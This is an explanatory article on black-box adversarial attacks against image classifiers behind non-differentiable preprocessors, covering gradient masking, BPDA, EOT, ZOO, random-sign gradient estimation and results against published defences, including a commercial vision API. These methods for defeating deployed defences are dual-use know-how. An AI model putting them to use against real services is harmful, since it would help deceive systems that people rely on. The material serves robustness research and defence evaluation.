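# Query-based black-box attacks on image classifiers with non-differentiable preprocessing

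## Image classifiers, their preprocessing, and attacks by query

An image classifier is a program that guesses what a picture shows. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and changes to a picture that a person would hardly notice can cause them to misclassify it. A query-based black-box attack finds such changes without looking inside the program. The attacker submits images and uses the answers to choose what to submit next. Nearly every working classifier also resizes, crops, rounds, compresses or otherwise alters its input before the network receives it. Some of these alterations have no usable derivative, which stops attacks that need one, and for a time researchers considered this a defence. It is a separate question, mostly for experiments to settle, whether these alterations also hinder attackers who never had access to derivatives.

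### The classifier and its preprocessor

Much of the research uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard benchmark has 1,000 categories, such as tench, goldfish and great white shark. PyTorch's *resnet50*, a widely used network, has about 25.6 million parameters. It takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, 150,528 numbers in all, and returns a score for each category. The category with the highest score is the predicted class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Without an attack, the predicted class is correct for 76.13% or 80.858% of test images, depending on which of two published sets of weights the user loads.

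Photographs are rarely 224 × 224 pixels, so the PyTorch code for the older weights resizes each image to 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224 × 224 square. It then rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 and shifts and scales each colour by fixed constants. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) treat such steps as a function t, the preprocessor, and write the whole pipeline as f∘t, where f is the classifier. An attacker who submits x therefore gets back f(t(x)).

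Four ordinary preprocessors affect an attacker's changes in rather different ways:

- Cropping from 256 × 256 to 224 × 224 discards about 23% of the pixels. Changes to the border have no effect at all.
- Resizing makes each new pixel a weighted sum of old ones. This is a linear operation with a perfectly good derivative.
- Rounding to 8 bits allows only the values 0, 1/255, 2/255 and so on up to 1. The usual file formats store images this way, so a value of 0.5 has to become 127/255 or 128/255 before anyone can upload it.
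- JPEG compression converts small blocks of the image into frequencies and rounds the results, more coarsely at lower quality settings.

Rounding is what spoils the derivative in the last two. As the input moves, the output stays where it is and then jumps.

### Adversarial examples and the margin loss

An adversarial example is an image x′ that the classifier gets wrong, made by changing an original image x by no more than a set distance, the perturbation budget ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may not change any individual pixel by more than ε (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). Papers write ε in different units, so a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing each of the 150,528 values by 8/255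 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 12.2. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 under both norms, which is small for ℓ2 but the largest possible for ℓ∞. An ℓ2 budget therefore allows a few large changes that an ℓ∞ budget does not. For a pipeline, the relevant distance is between the submitted images, before t acts on them.

Carlini and colleagues concede that these budgets are a highly limited model of real threats, since a real attacker has no particular reason to stay within them. They defend the budgets by arguing that a system that fails against such small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

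An attack can fix the perturbation budget ε and look for any error within it, or it can look for the smallest change that produces an error and report the size of that change. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) calls the results constrained and optimized perturbations, respectively. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any class other than the true one, while a targeted attack must produce a class the attacker chose beforehand, which is strictly harder.

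To make progress, an attacker needs a measure of how close an image is to being misclassified. A common choice is the margin loss:

margin loss = (score of the true class) − (highest score among the other classes)

It is positive while the classifier is right and negative once the classifier is wrong. Suppose a classifier has only three classes, and the attacker changes a photograph of a tench in two small steps. The scores below are invented for illustration.

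| Image | Tench | Goldfish | Great white shark | Margin loss | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 4.1 − 3.2 = 0.9 | tench |
| After one change | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.8 − 3.5 = 0.3 | tench |
| After two changes | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 3.5 − 3.7 = −0.2 | goldfish |

The untargeted attack has succeeded by the third row. A targeted attack aiming for "great white shark" would still be far from succeeding, because that class is 3.1 points behind the top class. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) computes the margin from raw scores, which respond to changes in the image more linearly than probabilities do. An attacker who receives all the probabilities loses little, since the difference between two raw scores equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. Some papers,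 including the one by Sitawarin and colleagues, reverse the sign, so the attacker tries to increase the margin instead of decreasing it.

### Attacking with the gradient

A white-box attacker knows the whole model and can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which is how fast the loss changes with each of the image's 150,528 values. One backward pass through the network computes all of these rates.

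The simplest use of them is the fast gradient sign method, which moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and checks the budget after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update, which in slightly simplified notation is:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

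Here L is a loss that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, ∇L is its gradient, α is the step size, and Π is the projection back into the budget. (With the margin loss, which the attacker wants to reduce, the plus sign becomes a minus.) For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection is clipping. For example, with ε = 2/255 and steps of 1/255, a pixel value that starts at 100/255 rises to 101/255 and then 102/255 if its gradient stays positive. A third step would take it to 103/255, so the projection returns it to 102/255. The attacker updates every value in the image this way at the same time, and recomputes the gradient after each step because it changes with the image.

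PGD works very well. Mądry and colleagues ran it from random starting points within the budget and found that the loss rose steadily and levelled off after a small number of steps. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They tested small images (handwritten digits and 32 × 32 photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset), so the result may not carry over to ImageNet, though PGD has become a standard attack there too.

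Without the gradient, the attacker loses nearly all of this information, because one query returns only the loss at one image, not the direction in which to change it. The attacker could estimate the gradient by nudging each value up and down in turn and measuring the loss. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, this would take 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries for a single step, as Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. Practical query attacks must use far fewer queries, so they either estimate the gradient roughly from random probes or search without one.

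### What an attacker without the gradient may see

A transfer attack avoids the problem by taking its gradients from another model. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute, runs a white-box attack on it, and hopes that the resulting images also fool the target. Success depends on how similar the two models are, and targeted attacks transfer poorly. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai, a commercial service, in which only 18% of the targeted examples transferred.

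Query attacks work on the target itself and are mainly divided by what it returns. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes score-based attacks, in which the attacker obtains the model's confidence scores, from decision-based (or "label-only") attacks, in which the attacker obtains only the final label. In the tench example, a score-based attacker would see the margin fall from 0.9 to 0.3 and know that the first change had helped, while a label-only attacker would see "tench" both times and learn nothing until the label changed.

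In a middle case, the classifier returns scores for only the few most likely classes. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), who surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers in *SoK*, observe that most real services work this way. They found only one published attack designed explicitly for this case, by Ilyas and colleagues.

Ilyas and colleagues also measured what each restriction costs. They ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255:

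| What each query returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last row is based on 100 images and the others on 1,000. Newer attacks need far fewer queries. NIST reports that recent ones typically need under 1,000 queries, but it does not separate targeted attacks from untargeted ones, which are easier.

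Their best-known result was an attack on a commercial system, the general labelling service of Google Cloud Vision. In 2018 the service returned a list of labels whose length varied from image to image, with confidence scores that did not add up to one, and Google published no full list of the labels. Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph of skiers, which the service labelled with terms such as "skiing", and tried to get it labelled "dog". They started from a photograph of a dog and alternated between moving the image closer to the skiers, as long as "dog" stayed on the returned list, and using queries to push the score for "dog" back up. The final image looked like the skiers, differed from the skiing photograph by at most 0.1 in any value, and was labelled "dog" with a score of 91%, though "snow" was still on the list at 84%. A limit of 0.1 is generous, about 25 steps out of 255, but the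 attackers had only the access that the service offered to any user. Queries were also fairly cheap then, at about $2,400 per million from Clarifai.

### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the pipeline still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal. Dong and colleagues define robust accuracy over all test images, including those the classifier got wrong before the attack, but define the success rate of an untargeted attack over only the images the classifier originally got right. For example, if a classifier is right on 760 of 1,000 images and the attack turns 608 of these into errors, the success rate is 608/760, or 80%, and the robust accuracy is 152/1,000, or 15.2%. Papers do not always use the same set of images, which can change the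 numbers for the same defence. Evaluations of query attacks should also report the number of queries per image, usually given as a median or a fixed query budget.

Robust accuracy measured in this way is an upper bound on the true figure. An image is truly robust if the pipeline classifies every permitted variant of it correctly, but there are too many variants to check. With 8-bit values and ε = 2/255, each of the 150,528 values has up to five permitted settings, which makes roughly 10^105,000 variants. An attack tries only a tiny fraction of them. If it finds an error, the image is not robust. If it finds none, the image is counted as robust, even though the attack may have missed an adversarial example.

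The gap can be large. Uesato and colleagues tested a preprocessor that had won a 2017 defence competition, a neural network trained to clean images before classification. The pipeline kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 2/255 against a transfer attack built on the undefended classifier. Because this preprocessor is differentiable, they could also run PGD on all of f∘t, which reduced the same pipeline's accuracy to 0%. They head the column for their own results "Adversarial Accuracy Bound" because a stronger attack might lower those numbers too.

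The bound also carries over from query attackers to white-box attackers, but not the other way, because a white-box attacker can do anything a query attacker can. Each adversarial example found by queries therefore counts against the pipeline's white-box robustness too. A failed query attack supports a much weaker conclusion, because the attacker may have run out of queries. Dong and colleagues describe two defences whose accuracy falls to zero, one after 10 iterations of an attack and the other after 100. They call the second more resistant to that attack, but its worst-case accuracy is no better. Although the adversarial examples remain, making an attacker use ten times as many queries may be worthwhile for a service that charges by the query or watches for suspicious traffic.

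## Why non-differentiable preprocessing was thought to protect, and why the argument fails

Papers on preprocessing use "non-differentiable" loosely, for three obstacles that call for different remedies. The first is a step function, such as rounding, which has a derivative of zero almost everywhere and none at its jumps. The second is a long computation, such as solving an optimisation problem for every image. It may well have a derivative, but one that takes too much computation or is too unstable to use. The third is randomness. A random crop is differentiable once the program has picked its position, but the program picks a new position for each image submitted.

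### Rounding a pixel, compressing a block

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the scale from 0 to 255. To round a value of 100, the preprocessor divides by 17 (5.88), rounds to the nearest whole number (6) and multiplies by 17 (102). Every value from 94 to 110 becomes 102. If an attacker changes the pixel from 100 to 101 or to 94, the output does not change, and the derivative is zero. At 93 the output drops to 85.

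JPEG rounds frequency coefficients instead of pixel values. The encoder separates brightness from colour, cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 values, and uses the discrete cosine transform to write each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It divides each pattern's coefficient by an entry in a quantisation table and rounds the result. The decoder multiplies by the same entries and inverts the transform.

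Take a flat grey block with all 64 values at 100, and the standard brightness table at quality 75. The encoder subtracts 128 from every value, leaving −28. The flat pattern's coefficient is eight times the mean, or −224, and the other 63 coefficients are zero. The table entry for the flat pattern is 8, so the encoder stores −28 and the decoder recovers 100 exactly. An attacker might now change the block in one of these ways:

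- Adding 2 to every pixel makes the flat coefficient −208. Dividing by 8 gives −26, a whole number, so the decoder returns 102 everywhere and the change survives intact.
- Adding 2 to half the pixels and subtracting 2 from the rest, in a checkerboard, leaves the flat coefficient alone. The largest of the others is about 13.1, and its table entry is 50. Since 13.1/50 is 0.26, it rounds to zero, as do the rest. The decoder returns the original grey block.
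- A checkerboard of plus and minus 4 raises that coefficient to 26.3. Now 26.3/50 is 0.53, which rounds to 1, and the decoder restores it as 50. Pixels near the middle of the block end up about 12 levels away from 100, three times as far as the attacker moved them.

JPEG removes some adversarial changes, particularly faint, fine-grained ones, and enlarges others. Its rounding step also has a zero derivative, so a gradient attack has no gradient to follow. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which describes a method for protecting photographs against deepfakes, identifies this zero derivative as the central obstacle to optimising an image through JPEG. Altering adversarial changes and blocking gradients are separate effects, and much of the confusion about preprocessing comes from treating evidence of one as evidence of the other.

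### Total variation minimisation and image quilting

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, proposed two more elaborate preprocessors as defences. Total variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and discards the rest. It then looks for an image z that solves

minimise ‖z − x‖₂ on the kept pixels + 0.03 · TV(z)

where TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of values 100, 104, 100, 104 has a total variation of 12, and a flat row has none. Small scattered changes add a lot of variation, so the solution tends to leave them out. An iterative solver finds z, and it starts from a different half of the pixels each time.

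Image quilting rebuilds an image from patches of other images. Guo and colleagues collected a million 5 × 5 pixel patches from ImageNet's training images. For each position on a grid, the preprocessor finds the stored patches closest to the input image at that position, picks one, and cuts the overlaps between neighbouring patches so that the seams don't show. None of the output's pixels come from the attacker's image. The attacker still influences which patches the preprocessor picks, but that choice is a step function of the input, so it stays the same under small changes and then switches.

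Guo and colleagues compared these two with three simpler preprocessors, and the five differ in which obstacles they present:

| Preprocessor | Setting | Step function | Long computation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | average over 30 crops of 90 × 90 | no | no | yes |
| Bit-depth reduction | 3 bits | yes | no | no |
| JPEG | quality 75 | yes | no | no |
| Total variation minimisation | half the pixels dropped | no | yes | yes |
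| Image quilting | 5 × 5 patches | yes | yes | yes, when it picks among the 10 nearest patches |

### The 2017 experiments

Guo and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with four methods: the fast gradient sign method, a ten-step version of it, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. DeepFool approximates the boundary between classes by a flat surface and steps towards it. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the size of the change to the image together with a penalty based on the margin loss. Guo and colleagues measured each change by dividing its ℓ2 norm by that of the image.

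Without preprocessing, the attacks nearly always succeeded. Preprocessing the same adversarial images before classifying them restored some of the accuracy. Averaging over crops raised it to between 40% and 60%, against a maximum of 76%, while total variation minimisation and quilting raised it to between 30% and 40%.

Retraining the network on preprocessed images helped much more. A network trained on quilted images withstood 80–90% of the attacks, even when the changes approached 8% of the image. The best combination applied cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting before passing images to a different network, Inception-v4. It classified about 71% of images correctly under every attack, compared with 75% without an attack.

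These figures are impressive until one looks at what the attacker was allowed to use. In the experiments so far, the adversarial images came from the original ResNet-50, with no preprocessor in front of it. In the vocabulary of query attacks, they are transfer attacks from f to f∘t. Guo and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the attacker had the retrained network itself but still did not know about the preprocessor. Accuracy then fell a good deal further. The table gives it for changes averaging 6% of the image, beside a network protected by ensemble adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples made from several other models:

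| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| Ten-step version | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

The comparison in the last column favours the preprocessing defences, because the attacker had the exact gradient of the adversarially trained network but only part of the gradient of each preprocessed pipeline. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that their defences had this advantage.

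Bit-depth reduction and JPEG did poorly in the harder test. Guo and colleagues concluded that a defence's strength in practice depends most on whether the attacker can incorporate the preprocessor into the attack. On this view, a median filter would be a weak defence because an attacker can differentiate through it. A strong defence should be both non-differentiable and random, like total variation minimisation and quilting. They left attacks designed to get around their defences to future work.

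### The argument in premises

Written out, the reasoning that made non-differentiability attractive runs roughly as follows:

1. Strong attacks need the gradient of the loss with respect to the submitted image.
2. The preprocessor removes that gradient.
3. So strong attacks fail.
4. So the pipeline is robust.

Guo and colleagues claimed only that their preprocessors make attacks difficult, not impossible. But a reader who takes their accuracy figures as a measure of robustness needs all four lines of the argument to hold.

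Line 4 does not follow from line 3, even if everything before it is true. Suppose a classifier computes its scores as usual but prints only the name of the top class. The printed answer is a step function of the image, so its derivative is zero or undefined everywhere, and line 2 holds. Yet the program puts every image in the same class as before. If a slightly altered tench came out as "goldfish" when the scores were visible, it still does. Uesato and colleagues, crediting earlier writers, point out that anyone can make any model non-differentiable without removing any of its adversarial examples.

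Unlike this example, a preprocessor also changes which images the pipeline gets wrong, as the faint checkerboard shows. This happens because t discards information, and the effect would be just as large if t had a usable derivative. A blur, for example, is differentiable and also removes fine textures.

### Obscurity and gradient masking

Uesato and colleagues turned the gap between lines 3 and 4 into a definition. Let m be the whole model, preprocessor included, ℓ a loss, and N(x) the set of images within the perturbation budget of x. The true adversarial risk is the average loss on the worst permitted image:

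L = E[ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(m(x′), y) ]

This maximum is out of reach for a large network, so an evaluation runs some attack A, which returns one image A(x) from N(x), and reports

L̂(A) = E[ ℓ(m(A(x)), y) ]

The model's obscurity to attack A is L − L̂(A). If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this equals the robust accuracy measured with A minus the true robust accuracy.

Obscurity cannot be computed either, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. With JPEG at quality 75 and ε = 2/255, Uesato and colleagues measured 15% accuracy on ImageNet under a transfer attack from the undefended classifier and 0% under an attack that used only queries. JPEG's obscurity to the transfer attack was therefore at least 15 percentage points, which accounts for all of its apparent robustness.

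The definition is mainly useful for thinking about an evaluation before running it. It is hard to tell in advance whether a new pipeline has adversarial examples, but often easy to tell whether a given attack would find them if they existed. An attack that follows gradients will not find them if the pipeline includes a rounding step, and an attack built on f alone cannot be relied on to find those of f∘t.

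Gradient masking is the most common source of obscurity: the defence has no gradients that an attacker can use, but it still has adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They divide these by cause, much as above: gradients that are missing or wrong ("shattered"), gradients that depend on chance, and gradients that vanish or explode in a very long computation. They also list signs of masking that anyone can look for in a set of results:

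- A single large gradient step does more damage than many small ones.
- An attack with less access does better than a white-box attack.
- Some images resist even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack success rate.

One defence, tested on the small CIFAR-10 images, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy against the white-box attack its designers had used, but only 67% against examples transferred from another model. The transfer attack did better despite having less access to the model, which suggested that the defence was masking gradients. A better white-box attack reduced accuracy to 30%.

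### Putting a gradient back: BPDA

Line 2 is only half true. By the chain rule, the gradient of the pipeline is a product of two factors:

∇ₓ L(f(t(x))) = Jₜ(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(f(u)), taken at u = t(x)

Jₜ(x) records how fast each output of the preprocessor changes with each input. For rounding it is zero, so the product is zero. The preprocessor leaves the other factor intact. This factor is the classifier's ordinary gradient at the preprocessed image, and an attacker who knows f can still compute it.

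Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, keeps the classifier's factor and puts something usable in place of Jₜ. In its simplest form the replacement is the identity, as if t did nothing:

1. Run the real preprocessor on the current image and classify the result.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the preprocessed image t(x).
3. Apply this gradient to x itself, take a step, and project back into the budget.
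4. Repeat.

Suppose 4-bit rounding turns a pixel value of 100 into 102, the attack budget is 8/255, and following the classifier's gradient at 102 means lowering the value. An attacker who used the true gradient of the whole pipeline would never change the pixel, because that gradient is zero. BPDA lowers the pixel to 99, then 98, and so on. The classifier still receives 102 until the pixel reaches 93, when it receives 85.

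Ignoring the rounding is about right on average. Suppose an attacker raises every pixel value by 2. Of the 17 values that round to the same level, only the top two cross into the next level, and each moves by 17. If the pixel values are evenly spread, the mean change after rounding is 2/17 × 17, which is still 2. Rounding concentrates the attacker's change in fewer pixels without reducing its total. A gradient step in a network with 150,528 inputs depends on many pixels at once, so this average matters more than the behaviour of any single pixel. PGD also tolerates some error in the gradient because it uses only the sign of each value.

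The identity is a good replacement only if t(x) ≈ x. Suppose a preprocessor shifted the picture ten pixels to the right. The classifier's gradient for column 50 would then belong to column 40 of the submitted image, but an attacker using the identity would apply it to column 50 and change the wrong pixels.

Only the simplest form of BPDA requires this condition. An attacker can replace t on the backward pass with any differentiable function that resembles it. For the shifted picture, the obvious choice is the shift itself. The forward pass should still use t. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing t on both passes worked much worse or not at all, presumably because the attacker then optimises against a different pipeline from the real one. BPDA also takes more iterations than an attack with exact gradients. It is a white-box attack and, as *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel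 Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) notes, assumes knowledge of both the classifier and the preprocessor.

### What BPDA did to the ImageNet defences

Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 behind each of Guo and colleagues' five preprocessors, using 1,000 random ImageNet images, each with a random target class. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG needed only BPDA with the identity. Cropping is differentiable, so they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws of the preprocessor. They combined BPDA and EOT for total variation minimisation and quilting.

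The strongest of these defences had kept over 60% accuracy at the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues considered, a change of 1% of the image, and Athalye and colleagues reproduced those results. Under the new attack, accuracy fell to 0% and every targeted attack succeeded. Athalye and colleagues' paper also states the budget as a root-mean-square change per value, but gives 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in the table of results. Only the smaller figure can be right, because pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a root-mean-square change of 0.05 would be at least 5% of any image. They add that quilting may hold up better against an attacker who does not know exactly how it works.

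Long computations protected classifiers no better than step functions did. PixelDefend, a defence tested on CIFAR-10, uses a generative model to move each image towards more probable pixel values before classification. Its designers considered a gradient attack on the whole pipeline impractical because gradients vanish over so many iterations. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient with BPDA and cut accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.031. Uesato and colleagues cut it to 10% at nearly the same ε using only queries. Because the two methods are quite different, their similar results are stronger evidence that the defence fails than either result alone.

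Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, including those of Guo and colleagues, all accepted at one machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks by Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially.

Other groups have since reported similar results for the simpler preprocessors. *Feature Distillation* (2018), which proposes a modified JPEG as a defence, reports that bit-depth reduction, quilting and total variation minimisation give no protection against BPDA on ImageNet. With ordinary JPEG, accuracy under attack is 0% at quality 75 and 45% at quality 10, but at quality 10 accuracy on unaltered images drops from 78% to 61%. The 45% is hard to interpret because coarse compression removes more of the attacker's change but also makes t(x) less like x, which weakens the attack.

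*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) addresses this ambiguity by trying several attacks on each compression method and reporting the most effective. The stronger attacks include a version of BPDA that replaces the identity with a neural network trained to imitate the compressor. The best attack reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 behind JPEG to 5.19% at ε = 4/255 and 0.24% at 8/255. Some newer compressors, trained to fill in realistic detail, did considerably better. One, MRIC, kept 39% at 4/255 and 6.4% at 16/255. Räber and colleagues argue that this is due to realism, not gradient masking. They may be right, but their attacks ran for only 10 steps by default, while Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, so a longer attack could well reduce accuracy further.

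### Preprocessors designed to defeat BPDA

Some defenders accepted these results and lowered their claims. *Shield* (2018), which compresses different parts of an image by different amounts, describes its method as not a complete solution and recommends combining it with other defences. Other defenders looked for a preprocessor that BPDA could not handle, and the obvious approach was to break the condition t(x) ≈ x.

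Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, argued that a preprocessor should preserve the predicted class of ordinary images, change the image a great deal, be random, and be non-differentiable. To meet these requirements, they combined the modified JPEG from *Feature Distillation*, whose rounding step is non-differentiable, with a random grid distortion. The distortion divides the picture into cells, moves the grid lines by up to 15% of their spacing, and stretches or squeezes the cells back into a regular grid. The result looks to a person like the same picture, slightly warped, but its root-mean-square pixel difference from the original is 0.19, compared with 0.03 for total variation minimisation.

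They tested the pipeline with targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images, allowing a root-mean-square change of up to 0.05, the limit given in the text of Athalye and colleagues. BPDA combined with EOT reduced accuracy to 58% and produced the target label on only 7% of the images. For most of the older preprocessors they tested with BPDA, accuracy fell below 5% within 50 rounds.

The same paper also contains an attack that works. Grid distortion is differentiable once the random numbers are fixed, so the attacker can ignore the compression, use EOT on the distortion alone, and keep checking whether the result fools the full pipeline. This attack reached a 40% success rate after 50 rounds and 90% after 7,424, leaving accuracy at 8%. The 58% accuracy under the first attack therefore overstated the pipeline's robustness by at least 50 points, mostly because the identity function approximates a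 warp badly.

Qiu and colleagues reply that the attack is too slow to be practical, since 10,000 rounds took almost 20 hours. They also show that more passes of compression slow it further. With three passes, it had not reached a 50% success rate after 10,000 rounds. These results do show that the attack is slow, but they are weak evidence of robustness because the attack deals with the compression by luck. A more sensible attacker would use the exact gradient for the distortion and the identity only for the compression. Nobody outside the group seems to have published that attack on this pipeline, so it is unknown how well the three-pass version would resist it.

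There is good evidence from a related defence that the choice of approximation matters this much. BaRT, proposed in 2019, applies a random series of transformations, and its designers tested it using BPDA with small neural networks trained to imitate each one. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt it for a ten-class subset of ImageNet and tried several approximations at ε = 16/255:

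| Gradient used for the transformations | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Trained imitations for most | 52.3% |
| The identity for all | 36.5% |
| Exact where one exists, trained imitations elsewhere | 25.2% |

The networks trained to imitate the preprocessing, the most elaborate option, did worst. One reason is that each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the networks could not reproduce a crop, which moves pixels much further. A BPDA attack may therefore fail more because the approximation is poor than because the defence is strong.

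Qiu and colleagues initially required only that t(x) differ from x. Their later paper, *An Effective and Efficient Preprocessing-based Approach to Mitigate Advanced Adversarial Attacks*, requires that no differentiable function approximate t well enough to supply gradients. This is the right condition for stopping BPDA in its general form, but it is much harder to verify, because a defender can only report the approximations that somebody has tried.

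More recent work has moved away from non-differentiability. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) chooses randomly among small, fully differentiable filters trained so that their gradients point in different directions, and presents this as an alternative to gradient masking. However, conflicting gradients could still hide adversarial examples instead of removing them, so this defence may also rely on obscurity.

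As a final reply, *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) proposes hiding the preprocessor behind a key, so that an attacker can neither differentiate nor approximate it, and refusing queries to that layer from anyone without the key. This would stop BPDA, which has to run the real preprocessor at every step. However, secrecy does not change which images the pipeline gets wrong. A public service must also answer queries to the whole pipeline, and Athalye and colleagues argue that any convincing threat model should allow them. An attacker who works from those answers does not need a copy of the preprocessor t or its derivative.

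## Estimating a gradient from random queries

An attacker who receives scores can estimate how steeply the margin loss changes in one direction with two queries, one on either side of the image. The full gradient of a 224 × 224 RGB image consists of 150,528 such slopes, and the practical problem is how many of them the attacker can leave unmeasured.

Below, L(x) is the margin loss of the whole pipeline on a submitted image x, so the attacker wants to make it negative. The derivations assume that L is smooth, which is nearly true when no rounding step precedes the classifier.

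### One value at a time

Nudging value number i up and down by a small amount h measures its slope by a finite difference:

slope i ≈ [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ] / (2h)

Here eᵢ is an image of zeros with a single 1 in position i. If h is 0.0001 and the two losses are 0.90002 and 0.89998, the slope is 0.00004/0.0002, or 0.2.

This is accurate but, at 536,406 queries for one full gradient of Inception-v3, very expensive. A gradient attack may need hundreds of gradients.

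*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) avoids full gradients by sampling. In each iteration, the attack picks 128 values at random, uses 256 queries to measure their slopes, and changes only those values. It sets the size of each change with Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps running averages of past slopes. One extra query, at x itself, also gives the curvature along every sampled value, but a version that used the curvature was slower than the Adam version.

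ZOO made Inception-v3 misclassify 88.9% of 150 ImageNet images. Each attack ran for at most 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, which is fewer than it would take to estimate one full gradient. ZOO achieved this only by searching over a coarse 32 × 32 change and enlarging it to full size, which left 3,072 values to optimise instead of 268,203. A white-box attack succeeded on every image with changes about a third as large in ℓ2 norm. Chen and colleagues also tried one deliberately hard targeted attack, which aimed to get an image of a bagel classified as a "grand piano". It first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

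The ZOO paper notes that an attack usually doesn't need an accurate gradient, since the fast gradient sign method works with only the signs of the gradient's components. ZOO makes little use of this, because it measures a few slopes precisely and leaves the rest unknown. The alternative is to estimate all the slopes roughly at the same time.

### All values at once

Let u be a list of random signs, one for each value in the image, with +1 and −1 equally likely. The attacker moves the whole image by σu, then by −σu, and computes

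ĝ = [ L(x + σu) − L(x − σu) ] · u / (2σ)

This costs two queries however large the image is. To see what it measures, expand the loss around x, writing g for the true gradient and H for the matrix of second derivatives:

L(x ± σu) = L(x) ± σ(g·u) + (σ²/2)·uᵀHu ± (terms of order σ³)

Subtracting one from the other removes L(x) and the curvature term. Dividing by 2σ leaves g·u, the slope of the loss along u, with an error of order σ². For a small σ, then, ĝ ≈ (g·u)u, and its i-th value is

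ĝᵢ ≈ gᵢuᵢ² + (sum over all other j of gⱼuⱼuᵢ)

Since uᵢ² is always 1, the first term is exactly the slope the attacker wants. Each term in the sum is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the sum averages to zero. The mean of ĝ is therefore the gradient.

For example, suppose an image has only two values and the gradient is (3, 1). If u is (+1, +1), the slope along u is 4 and the estimate is (4, 4). If u is (+1, −1), the slope is 2 and the estimate is (2, −2). The other two sign patterns give the same two estimates. Neither estimate is close to (3, 1), but their average is exactly (3, 1).

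The size of the error follows in a few lines. Every list of d signs has squared length d, so the squared length of ĝ is d(g·u)². The average of (g·u)² is ‖g‖², because the cross terms cancel as before, and so the average squared length of ĝ is d‖g‖². Subtracting the squared length of its mean gives an expected squared error of (d − 1)‖g‖². Averaging over q independent directions divides this by q:

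expected squared error = (d − 1)/q · ‖g‖²

In the two-value example, d − 1 is 1 and ‖g‖² is 10, and both estimates do miss by a squared distance of 10.

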